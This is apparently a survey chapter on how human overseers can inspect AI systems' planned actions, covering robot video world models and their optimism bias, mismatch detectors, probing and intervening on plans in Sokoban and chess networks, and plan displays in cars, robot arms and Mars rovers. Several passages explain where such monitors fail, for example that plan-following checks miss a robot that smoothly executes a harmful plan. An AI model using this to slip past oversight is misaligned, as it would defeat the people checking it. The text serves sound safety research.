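An error like the imaginary grasp is worse than a random one, since it makes a bad plan look good. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this tendency optimism bias and define it as

$$\mathrm{OB}=\mathbb E\big[\,Y(\hat v^-)\,\big]$$

where $\hat v^-$ is the predicted video for actions that fail in reality, and $Y$ is 1 if the video shows the task succeeding and 0 otherwise. They report the opposite, failure preservation, which is $1-\mathrm{OB}$ expressed as a percentage. To create the failures, they changed successful actions in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go early, tilting the wrist or overshooting the object. A vision-language model judged the videos, after checks in which it agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time.

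| Model | Completes the task under normal actions | Failure preservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| Same, with further training on one robot's recordings | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| Same, with further training on one robot's recordings | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| WAN 2.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |

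The further training made the smaller DreamDojo much better at showing normal tasks, but more likely to show success when the actions should fail. Neither a larger model nor good performance on normal tasks reliably reduced this error. WAN 2.1, which takes text instructions instead of motor commands, had the best score of the twelve configurations. This may be partly because it often fails to show success even when it should, and a model that showed every attempt failing would score 100.

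Yang and colleagues blame training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations. In their account, the predicted video combines two influences:

$$p(\hat v\mid o_0,a)\;\propto\;p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v\mid o_0)\;p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v\mid o_0,a)$$

The prior reflects what usually follows a scene like the starting image $o_0$, and the residual reflects what the actions $a$ add. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the training recordings end in success, so the prior odds of success are 19 to 1. If the model has learned only weakly that a loose grip leads to a drop, a loose grip might shift the odds towards failure by a factor of 5, and the model will still show success about 79% of the time. If it had learned the connection well, the factor might be 1,000, and it would show success about 2% of the time.

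Recordings of failures should therefore help, though they may not be enough. In *WorldOracle*, about a fifth of the main robot's training attempts were failed or poor, yet most models still often predicted the wrong outcome.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) ran robot policies inside seven video models and compared the results with the same policies in a conventional simulator or on a real robot. It looked for small scene changes that made a policy start to fail. In its illustration, moving a laundry basket makes a policy's success rate collapse, but the video model still predicts a high one. On the simulated two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated how much such a change affected success. The predicted videos also misrepresented why policies failed. In one case, the robot actually dropped a cloth, but the video showed it trying to grasp the basket. Someone who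 used that video to fix the policy would work on the wrong problem.

### Unusual actions

The models also predict less well when the actions differ from expert demonstrations. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including the WAMs LingBot-VA and Motus, with 1,750 action sequences. These included expert demonstrations, expert actions replayed from a different starting position, expert actions with small changes, actions from a learned policy, and samples from everything the robot could feasibly do. A simulator supplied the true result for each sequence.

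For models trained only on expert demonstrations, the unusual actions raised the error in the gripper's path by 1.0 to 3.5 cm, on a measure that combines position and rotation. The share of videos with obvious visual faults, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Videos that look clean but show a different movement from the one in the commands are more dangerous, because the viewer has no visible fault to notice.

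Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error for all six models. Motus's combined score, which adds a fixed penalty for visually faulty videos, fell from 0.071 to 0.037. This is encouraging for inspection because an overseer most needs a reliable prediction when the robot is about to do something unusual.

### Watching for a mismatch while the robot moves

A predicted video may be more useful during a task, when each new camera image can show whether events are following the prediction. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted video to decide when a robot should replan. The robot runs Motus, which predicts 64 actions and the matching images at once. As the robot moves, a small network called FFDC receives the latest real image, the predicted images, the remaining actions and the instruction. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the robot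 replans if that number is below 0.5. The researchers trained the network on successful runs, a few failed runs, and successful runs whose actions they had corrupted.

They tested it on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, including stacking bowls and clearing a table.

| When the robot makes a new plan | Success | Time per task | Plans per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After every 16 actions | 65.8% | 84 s | 25.4 |
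| After every 64 actions | 61.7% | 39 s | 6.4 |
| When FFDC detects a problem | 75.0% | 41 s | 6.6 |

Someone who had to approve every plan would get about 25 requests per task with the shortest plans and fewer than seven with FFDC.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues removed each of FFDC's inputs in turn. On five hard tasks, the complete version succeeded 76.4% of the time. Removing the predicted images lowered this to 71.6%, the largest drop from removing any single input. The same robot with no check, replanning after every 64 actions, succeeded 74.0% of the time. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so a two-point difference could be chance, but the predicted images do seem to give FFDC useful information.

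The FFDC check is useful but far from certain. Wang and colleagues examined matched runs without it. The robot failed in 77.8% of the cases where FFDC would have triggered a new plan, and in 31.6% of the cases where FFDC would have let it continue.

Qin and colleagues also use the predicted frames to recover from mistakes. Their system, FAVOR, saves each predicted frame and compares it with the real image taken when the robot should have reached that point. If the two differ in a way that matters for the task, a vision-language model uses both to write a short instruction for getting back on course, such as "pick up the cup". The robot follows the instruction and then resumes the task.

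The detector separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.992, yet recovery barely improved the results. Success rose from 97.85% to 98.10% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and from 72.60% to 72.98% on a harder version, where recovery avoided only about one failure in seventy. The AUROC applies to whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the alarms came early enough. It is also harder to pick up a dropped cup than to detect that it was dropped.

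A person could do the vision-language model's job here, which is to compare two pictures and write a sentence. But FFDC and FAVOR both test whether events are following the plan, so a robot that smoothly carried out a harmful plan would match its own video and never set off an alarm.

### Leaving the video out

Generating video takes time. In the real-robot table above, the robot that replanned after every 16 actions made about 19 more plans per task than the one that replanned after every 64, and it took about 46 seconds longer, or roughly 2.4 seconds per extra plan. Turning predictions into pictures adds more time. In the simulated tests, FFDC took 0.015 seconds per check because it worked on latent states, while a check that compared decoded pixels took 1.16 seconds. A robot can therefore use its predictions without producing a frame for a person to see.

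Developers can also skip predicting future images while the robot runs. Wang and colleagues cite Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy as methods that save computation by relying on latent features or skipping the explicit rollout. The subtitle of the Fast-WAM paper is a question about whether world action models need "test-time future imagination". Qin and colleagues explain that Fast-WAM separates two possible benefits of video, one from learning to predict it during training and one from generating it while the robot works. Developers have less reason to generate video at run time if more of the benefit comes from training.

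Removing the video also removes the checks that depend on it. FAVOR compares frames, so Qin and colleagues built it on a variant of Fast-WAM that still generates them. FFDC can run on latent predictions alone, but a robot that makes no predictions at run time would not supply the input that mattered most in Wang and colleagues' tests. Comparing success rates may not reveal the drawbacks of dropping the video, because a robot can do equally well on ordinary tasks and still be harder to stop on an unusual one.

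For such a robot, an overseer would have to rely on a separate world model's video of the chosen actions, and the robot would have to carry out exactly those actions. The video's usefulness would then depend on whether the separate model shows the gripper missing when those actions would make it miss.

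## Sokoban networks: reading a plan from an agent with no explicit model

Researchers have read plans, in some cases dozens of moves ahead, from a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban without a world model. This network is the best-studied comparison with agents that have a separate world model. Those agents seem easier to inspect, because a model-free policy has no part dedicated to predicting what follows an action. An overseer of a model-free policy can inspect only the network that picks the actions, as with a robot that generates no video at run time.

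### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban and named it Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its most successful version has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers of neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, in passes called "ticks". It then outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward.

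The network learned from rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step, and training never required it to predict the next board. After a billion steps it solved 99% of test levels. I2A, an agent that rolls out an explicit world model for 15 steps, solved 84% in the same setup.

Guez and colleagues argued that a planner should perform better with more time to compute, so they made the agent stand still at the start of a level. It then solved considerably more levels. This suggests that the agent plans, but an agent relying on learned habits might also benefit from extra computation.

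### Asking each square what will happen there

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC network. They guessed that it would store its plan on the squares of the board, in the form of two facts about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

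Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The probe for a question takes the 32 numbers $g$ that one layer holds for one square and computes a score $l_k=w_k^\top g$ for each answer $k$. It has only 160 parameters, so it can hardly work out a plan by itself. Bush and colleagues generated the labels automatically by letting the agent finish each level and recording what it did. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

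For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which measures how well the probe identifies each answer and then averages the five results. A perfect probe scores 1. These are the scores for the second layer:

| What the probe sees | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
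| --- | --- | --- |
| The network's numbers for one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The board at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The network's numbers for a 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| The board in a 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The 3×3 comparison is fairer because a single square of the board gives almost no information about the future. The network's numbers still predict the future much better than the board does. The numbers for one square are nearly as informative as those for nine, so the network seems to store each fact on the square it concerns. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

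But an overseer would need the whole path to be right. The second-layer probe finds about 92% of the squares from which the agent will push a box in a given direction. If its errors were independent, it would find all of twenty such squares only about 19% of the time. Bush and colleagues say the decoded plans often contain mistakes, though these are usually minor and mostly concern how the agent walks between pushes. The arrows also don't show the order of the moves.

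Bush and colleagues also tested a more obvious idea, that the network stores a list of its next ten moves. The probes for this list had 64 times as many parameters but only slightly outperformed the baseline. Someone who tested only for this format might have concluded that the network had no readable plan.

### How the plan forms

Decoding the arrows after each tick shows how the plan develops. Paths extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent first plans to push a box down into a corridor, which is the shortest route but would block its way to another box. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that works. When Bush and colleagues gave the agent 15 extra ticks before its first move, the decoded plans predicted what it did with steadily increasing accuracy.

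They also built levels where one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with a search that works backward from the far end and takes longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor.

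In five examples with the longest corridor, the decoded plan included the fatal push at the point when the agent would normally move. Without extra time, the agent made the push and failed. After waiting for five steps, it had a different plan and solved all five levels. An overseer who saw the first plan could have prevented the failure by making the agent wait. This makes it a promising case for inspection, though nobody tested it with a person. The overseer would also see many early plans that the agent was about to correct anyway.

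The agent sometimes delays without being made to. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their DRC network often walked in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Its decoded plans were worse than usual when it started circling, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at similar moments in other episodes, and they improved faster while it circled. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which someone watching only the moves could have mistaken for a malfunction.

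### Changing the plan

A decoded plan may still have no influence on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and observed what the agent did. For a square where they wanted the network to represent answer $k$, they added the probe's own vector for that answer:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. They then added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short option and the vector for a direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size instead.

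| Layer they changed | Agent takes the long path | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because almost any disturbance might push the agent off its usual route. The random vectors' results varied widely, but their averages were far lower in most cases. Arrows decoded after a successful intervention also showed the agent following a new plan, which is better evidence than the detour alone.

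Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on levels that it never solved without extra time, each containing a blocked-corridor trap. Adding a single correct step to its plan led the agent to solve some of these levels.

### Why intervention is stronger evidence than decoding

Suppose a network stores its plan in two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both are $1$ when it plans to go right and $-1$ when it plans to go left, but only $x_1$ affects the move. A probe that computes $0.2x_1+0.8x_2$ reads the plan perfectly. If the plan is to go left, the smallest change that moves the probe's output from $-1$ to $1$ gives

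$$x_1\approx-0.41,\qquad x_2\approx1.35$$

The probe now outputs "right", but $x_1$ is still negative, so the agent goes left. The intervention reveals a problem that no number of ordinary recordings would have shown, because the two numbers always agree in those recordings.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say that a network causally represents a plan only if a simple probe can read the plan and changing the network's activations to alter the probe's output also changes the agent's actions to match. They tested this on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones, usually changing the activations for one square.

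| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect on actions | Best-case effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The effect is the share of interventions after which the agent acted as intended. For the best-case figure, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without creating an obvious dead end. The probe for the next box predicted quite well, but changing its answer rarely changed what the agent did. An overseer using that probe would have a fairly accurate forecast that mostly didn't drive the agent's behaviour.

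The agent's own steps look much harder to control in the experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues than in those by Bush and colleagues, who changed every square on the short path and repeated the change at each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their smaller changes left contradictory information on other squares. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the information being changed.

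Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found a better place to intervene by inspecting all 96 channels of a DRC network by hand. A channel is one of the 32 numbers per square in one layer. In 59 of the channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Changing the channels for the agent's steps redirected it 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% with the earlier probe. For box pushes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. They attribute the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that were merely correlated with the plan, as in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$.

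They also found parts of a transition model, a rule for what each move does to the board. The weights between channels extend a path one square at a time in the direction of the push and assign negative values to walls and other obstacles. The researchers trained the network with a model-free method, but that doesn't rule out a model inside it.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban is a small game, and the DRC network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has only 1.29 million parameters. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the 109-million-parameter network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search through possible moves that the engine normally uses. The network plays very strongly on its own, and it keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares.

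From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. They made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied the network's activations for one square from the altered position into its calculation for the original. The activations for the square where the player's second move would land were unusually important. Replacing them in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important of the other squares had an effect less than a third as large on the scale they used.

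A probe could also read this later move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely, so these figures don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this depends strongly on the position.

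A network that looks ahead also may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where learned priors override the look-ahead. An overseer could therefore find the winning line inside the network and still see it play a different move.

### What a separate world model adds

An overseer can inspect a separate world model directly, and in many designs its outputs have a known meaning. If a developer trains one output to predict reward and another to predict the camera image, anyone can compare both with what happens later. The overseer can also give the model a different action and see what it predicts. A DRC network has no input for hypothetical actions, so Bush and colleagues had to build special levels and alter the network's activations to see an alternative plan.

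But a separate model's outputs aren't always readable. Inspecting agents such as MuZero and the JEPA planners still requires most of the work the Sokoban researchers did.

For each new concept, someone has to guess what the network represents and in what form, then collect labels, fit a probe and test it by intervention. Because the agent's future moves depend on its own behaviour, Bush and colleagues also trained new probes for each stage of training they examined. Labels were easy to get in Sokoban because the agent's later moves supplied them. Labels for whether a robot's route will frighten someone can't be collected automatically in this way.

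Sokoban also suits this method unusually well because the whole situation is visible on a grid and the DRC network's activations are laid out on the same grid. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a more ordinary network playing Sokoban, and early evidence of them in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

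A separate model has no clear performance advantage in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work in which DRC agents outperformed model-based agents like MuZero. A developer might therefore choose a model-free policy for its performance, and the overseer would have only that policy to inspect.

An agent trained inside a world model may not use that model when it acts. Dreamer's policy acts without rollouts, so an overseer who wants to know why it chose an action is in much the same position as with a DRC network. In Sokoban, the trained agent always takes its most probable move, so running it in a copy of the game shows exactly what it will do, without probes or a learned model. For a robot in a crowded lobby, nobody has an exact copy of the world, and a forecast from a learned model may be wrong.

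Decoded plans could serve as a second check on a world model's forecast. Suppose the world model predicts that a robot will go around a group of people, but a probe that has passed intervention tests indicates that the policy plans to go through them. One of the two is wrong, and an overseer could stop the robot before finding out which.

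## Displays of planned motion in cars, robot arms and Mars rovers

Reading a plan from a network's activations is still limited to the laboratory, but people already view planned motion on screens in other settings. Passengers in driverless taxis see the path their car is about to take. Operators watch a simulated robot arm move before the real one does, and NASA's rover drivers simulate a drive on Mars before they send the commands. These viewers differ in how long they have to look, how much they know, and whether they can stop the motion.

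### What riders and drivers see

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows its passengers a simplified live map. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from the first months of the paid service, Waymo's design lead Ryan Powell says that a green path marks where the car is heading and flat blue rectangles mark other vehicles. The map draws pedestrians and cyclists from the measurements of the car's lidar, a laser distance sensor, so riders can see arms and legs moving. The screen also explains the car's behaviour in short messages. In an example from Waymo (2019), it shows "yielding to pedestrians" while the car stays stopped for longer than usual.

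Powell's team originally drew other vehicles from lidar points too. Lasers reflect only off the sides that face the car, so the vehicles looked half-finished, almost like an error. The team worried that riders would doubt the technology, so they switched to rectangles. The half-finished vehicles were closer to what the lidar had measured, though, and a complete rectangle doesn't show that software filled in the far side.

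Waymo's newest in-car display shows less than earlier versions. *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens whose content depends on where people sit, and a "Calm Mode" that dims the screen and leaves very little trip information. Riders can also use a voice assistant to have the car pull over, but the assistant has no access to real-time driving data, so it can't tell them why the car just braked.

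Waymo riders can't veto a manoeuvre. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, they can start the ride, contact support, or tap "Pull over", which makes the car look for a safe place to stop. They aren't allowed to use the driving controls.

In a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the person in the driver's seat is responsible for the car at all times. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, describes a touchscreen picture of the road that shows detected vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and curbs. The picture highlights objects that the system is "actively controlling for". Tesla's support page, also called *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, adds that a blue line shows the driving path.

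Tesla warns that this picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, and that the system uses camera data that may not appear in it. Tesla also tells drivers never to predict whether the car will stop at an intersection. The car changes lanes without asking for confirmation. Once a lane change has begun, the turn signal may not cancel it, so the driver has to use the steering wheel, the brake or another control.

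Both companies' screens show the present scene and the planned path. In describing its screen, neither company mentions a forecast of what other road users will do, although both have described networks that make such forecasts. A rider can see a cyclist and a green path that crosses in front of the cyclist, but not whether the system expects the cyclist to slow down, so the rider has to work out the consequences of the plan.

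### Whether the car drives by what is drawn

In a traditional modular system, one program turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, and another plans a path from the list. A screen can draw the same list:

$$z=\text{perceive}(o),\qquad \text{path}=\text{plan}(z),\qquad \text{screen}=\text{draw}(z)$$

In an end-to-end system, a network learns to go from sensor readings to a path without necessarily passing through such a list. Developers can still attach an auxiliary head $D$ that lists objects for the screen:

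$$h=E(o),\qquad \text{path}=\pi(h),\qquad \text{screen}=\text{draw}(D(h))$$

Here $h$ is the network's latent state, which both the planning part $\pi$ and the head read separately.

Suppose modular and end-to-end cars each meet 10,000 pedestrians and plan paths that ignore 10 of them. If the modular cars' mistakes all come from missing list entries, passengers could see 10 gaps on the screen, each of them dangerous. Suppose the end-to-end cars' head misses 100 pedestrians, independently of the planning part. Passengers would see 100 gaps, nearly all harmless because the cars still respond to those pedestrians, and on average only 0.1 of the 10 dangerous mistakes would coincide with a gap. Real errors would overlap more, since a pedestrian missing from $h$ is missing from both outputs, but the screen would still be a poor guide to what the car will do.

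Researchers have tried to build end-to-end planners whose readable outputs matter. Wenyuan Zeng and colleagues published an "interpretable neural motion planner" in 2019. From lidar readings and a map, their network detects vehicles and forecasts their movement, and also produces a cost for every position that the car could occupy at each future moment. The planner samples many feasible paths and picks the cheapest:

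$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_t C_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $(x_t,y_t)$ is the car's position at time $t$ on path $\tau$. The detections and the costs come from the same features, but the costs aren't computed from the detections. A picture of the detected vehicles is therefore a by-product, whereas a picture of $C$ shows exactly what determined the choice. The trouble is that a patch of high cost doesn't come with a reason. An engineer could see that the planner avoided the left lane without knowing whether it was because of a truck.

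UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues published in 2023, links prediction and planning more closely. Its tracking and mapping modules pass learned vectors to the motion-forecasting module, which passes vectors to the planner. When the car is running, a last step also moves the planned path away from areas that the network predicts will be occupied. An error in the occupancy prediction can therefore change the path, so an overseer who inspects that prediction sees something the plan depends on.

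More recent work has made the picture optional again. *OccVLA* (2025) describes a driving model that learns to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Developers can decode this prediction into a picture for people, and can skip the occupancy step while the car is driving to save computation. The prediction still helps during training, as it does for the robots that learn from video and then drop the video branch.

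Waymo's current system falls between the two designs. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that is trained end to end but also produces compact lists of objects, their attributes and road features alongside its learned numbers. The final part, the "World Decoder", predicts other road users' behaviour and generates paths, which a separate onboard program then checks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that one advantage of the intermediate outputs is that engineers can test them separately, for example by checking whether the system found all the objects known to be in a scene.

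The car's planned path may still depend on information that boxes on a screen wouldn't show. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes may be clear, but a part of the network that interprets whole scenes can prompt the car to turn around. A display of lanes and boxes would show an open road and no reason for the turn. Waymo doesn't say which of the network's outputs feed the riders' screen.

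Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, recalled that the company once preferred explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but found it hard to write human values into code and moved to an end-to-end design. In an earlier keynote, in 2023, he described separate network outputs for lanes, objects and occupied space, with planning as "one more task" that a network could perform once it had them. Tesla's public descriptions don't show how much the current network relies on the objects it draws. Tesla's engineers could find out by deleting a pedestrian from the object output and checking whether the path changes, much as the Sokoban researchers altered plans inside their networks.

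Written explanations raise the same problem. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier systems that describe driving decisions in words without basing the words on the driving system's intermediate outputs. A message such as "yielding to pedestrians" is useful to an overseer only if the car would have moved if the pedestrians had not been there.

### How displays affect trust and takeover

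Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a display of an automated car's uncertainty with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowy drive. One group saw a continuous indicator of how well the car could drive itself in the snow, and the other didn't. Drivers with the indicator took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking at things other than the road. They also trusted the system less, which Helldin and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust.

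The result is encouraging, but the indicator showed drivers only when to be careful, not the planned path. It was also part of a simulation that the researchers controlled. A real network can be confident and wrong, and a driver who had learned to look away while the indicator was high would then react more slowly.

Mark Colley and colleagues (2021) tested displays that use colour to mark the different kinds of things a car recognises. They ran two online studies, one with 32 people watching a simulation and another with 41 watching real driving footage. Drawing the colours over the view of the road, as augmented reality would, improved people's awareness of the situation without much mental effort. Nobody had to take control, so the studies don't show whether greater awareness would have led to better interventions.

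Waymo and Helldin's team had different aims. Powell says Waymo's screen is meant to reassure passengers, and his team dropped a way of drawing cars partly because it might cause doubt. That is reasonable for passengers who can't steer, but a company that keeps whichever design makes people feel safest may remove the signs that something is wrong. An overseer needs a display that lowers their trust when something may be wrong.

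A Tesla driver who doubts the planned path can intervene, but looking at the screen is risky because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a one-second glance. The car uses a cabin camera to monitor the driver's attention and warns drivers who repeatedly look away from the road. Tesla requires drivers to watch the road, and they would neglect that job if they studied the drawn path closely enough to check it. The view through the windscreen is usually better evidence than the drawn path.

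### Previewing a robot arm's movement

A robot arm can usually wait while an operator reviews its plan. In MoveIt, a widely used open-source program for planning arm movements, the operator can ask for a plan, watch a simulated arm carry it out on a screen, and then press a separate button to run it. The animation and the motors use the same stored series of joint positions and times, so the operator sees the plan that will run. MoveIt also has a button that plans and runs in one step, which lets the operator skip the review.

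A preview like this can still be wrong about the surroundings. If somebody has put a toolbox in the arm's path since the robot's last scan, the preview won't show it and the real arm will hit it.

Mixed reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the real world, can make such errors visible. Eric Rosen, David Whitney and colleagues (2017) built a system in which a person wearing a headset sees a virtual arm perform the planned movement beside the real robot. They asked 32 participants to judge whether movements would collide with blocks on a table, and compared the headset with a two-dimensional display and with no visualisation. With the headset, participants were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than with the next best method.

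The headset overlays the plan on the person's view of the actual table, so the person can see the virtual arm pass through a real block even if the robot has not detected the block. An ordinary simulation shows only the obstacles in the robot's model. The person can therefore notice objects that the robot has missed, much as someone looking through a car's windscreen can notice a pedestrian missing from the display.

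The task was also well suited to human judgement. Participants answered a question about geometry, and the movement was short, with only a few blocks, all in plain view. But someone who approves a grasp needs to know whether the cup will slip, which a drawing of the arm doesn't show. Generated videos do show the cup, but in the tests of robot video models they were much less reliable about objects than about the arm.

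Uwe Gruenefeld and colleagues (2020) compared three headset displays for people who work next to a robot arm and need to keep out of its way. The displays showed the arm's future path, a moving preview of the arm, or the volume of space the arm would occupy. Participants did a small mental task in the shared workspace. The volume display required the least head movement and felt safest. People using it let the arm come closer before they left the workspace, without triggering the safety shutdown.

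The volume contains less detail than the moving preview, but it directly shows bystanders where not to stand. It also makes mistakes more dangerous, since a person who stands closer because of the display has less room if the arm leaves the displayed volume.

### Simulating a drive on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) preview the arm movements and drives of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone et al., 2023) describes ArmSketch, a tool that calculates up to two arm positions for each rock target. It discards positions that the arm can't reach or that would cause a collision, and presents the rest for approval. It also adds the moves between activities and applies operating rules, such as never pointing a particular camera above the horizon while its dust cover is open.

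ArmSketch generated 233 of the 300 arm sequences the team had produced by October 2022. Planners generally don't use it for one-time activities or for investigating and recovering from faults, so the least familiar movements depend more on individual engineers.

For drives, the planners load three-dimensional terrain, built from images, into a program called MobSketch. They click on the terrain to place waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions, and can drag the waypoints to adjust the route. MobSketch turns the route into commands, passes them to a simulator called SSim, and draws the simulated wheel tracks on the terrain. According to NASA JPL's *User Interfaces*, SSim runs thousands of times faster than real time.

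SSim runs the rover's own flight software on Earth. Its inputs are the commands, the terrain, the rover's posture and the settings currently stored on board. A learned world model has to approximate how a system responds to commands, whereas SSim executes much of the actual system but has to model the ground under the wheels. The engineers have also found tens of fatal bugs in the flight software by feeding SSim random commands.

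On an average planning day, the team runs about 60 simulations of about 20 seconds each, which takes 20 minutes of computing. People spend the rest of the time looking at the results and changing the plan. Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* reports that drivers may simulate a manoeuvre up to 20 times, and sometimes try it with a full-scale rover in an outdoor sandbox. Planners train half-time for about a year to become certified.

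Much of the command-writing is automated, so planners concentrate on the terrain. A JPL poster by Townsend (2024) describes operators evaluating it, identifying hazardous areas, and tuning the models that predict wheel slip.

Planners can't preview the exact path of most drives because Perseverance's AutoNav software sets much of it, steering around obstacles it detects in the terrain ahead. By October 2022, AutoNav had controlled about three-quarters of the distance driven. The rover once covered 699.9 metres over three Martian days without anyone confirming its position at the start of each day.

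The engineers therefore approve boundaries as well as a route. Before the drive, they mark areas that the rover must stay in or keep out of, and use the terrain and the simulation results to set limits on its tilt, the angle of its suspension and the direction it faces. While driving, the rover checks for dozens of faults eight times a second, and stops if it exceeds a limit. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could stop the rover in time.

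### A sand ripple that had been safe before

In September 2022, Perseverance stopped 20 metres into a 200-metre drive. The planners had allowed up to 60% wheel slip, and the rover measured 65.5% as it climbed a sand ripple. With that much slip, the rover moves only about 35 centimetres when its wheels turn far enough to travel one metre. The team was surprised because the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip.

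Simulating the commands might not have revealed the problem, because the commands worked as intended but the sand did not behave as expected. Past success at the same location was also misleading. The slip limit protected the rover by catching an error the planners had not foreseen.

The engineers then decided to raise the limit to 90% slip because one front wheel was already at the crest of the ripple. On the second attempt, the rover moved forward until another limit, on average slip, stopped it when the average was 78% over 1.5 metres. The engineers changed the settings again, and on the third attempt the rover crossed the ripple. It drove 237 metres in total.

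Loosening a limit after it has stopped something can be a dangerous habit. But here the engineers had new measurements each time they did it, the rover was making progress, and the team had experience with earlier rovers in slippery terrain. They also knew that a mistake could strand the rover, since Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Of the 169 drives in the first year and a half, 15 ended in an unexpected fault. Stopping early is usually a minor failure for a robot that nobody can reach to repair, because the planners can look at the data and try again the next day.

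### The drives planned with an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that an AI model had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that engineers used Claude, an Anthropic model that can interpret images. Claude analysed images taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

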